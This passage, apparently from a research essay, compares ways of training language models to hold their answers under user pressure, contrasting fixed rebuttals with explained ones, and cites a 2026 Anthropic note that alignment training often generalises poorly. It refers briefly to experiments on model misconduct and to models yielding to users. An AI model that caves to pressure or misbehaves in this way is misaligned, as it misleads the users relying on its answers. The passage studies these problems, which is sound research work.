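The experiments concern misconduct, not faithfulness, and the similar dilemmas did not come from a search for the model's failures. But developers who train on worst-case inputs face the same choice about which outputs to train the model to produce. Huang and colleagues trained models on a fixed rebuttal that never examined the user's argument, while the training responses in Pressure-Tune explained why the user's answer was wrong. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that training on explanations may carry over further, though neither Huang and colleagues'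 experiments nor those on Pressure-Tune tested this directly.

Anthropic has since been less optimistic about its alignment training as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the internals of Anthropic's models and now also aims to predict how training will affect their alignment.
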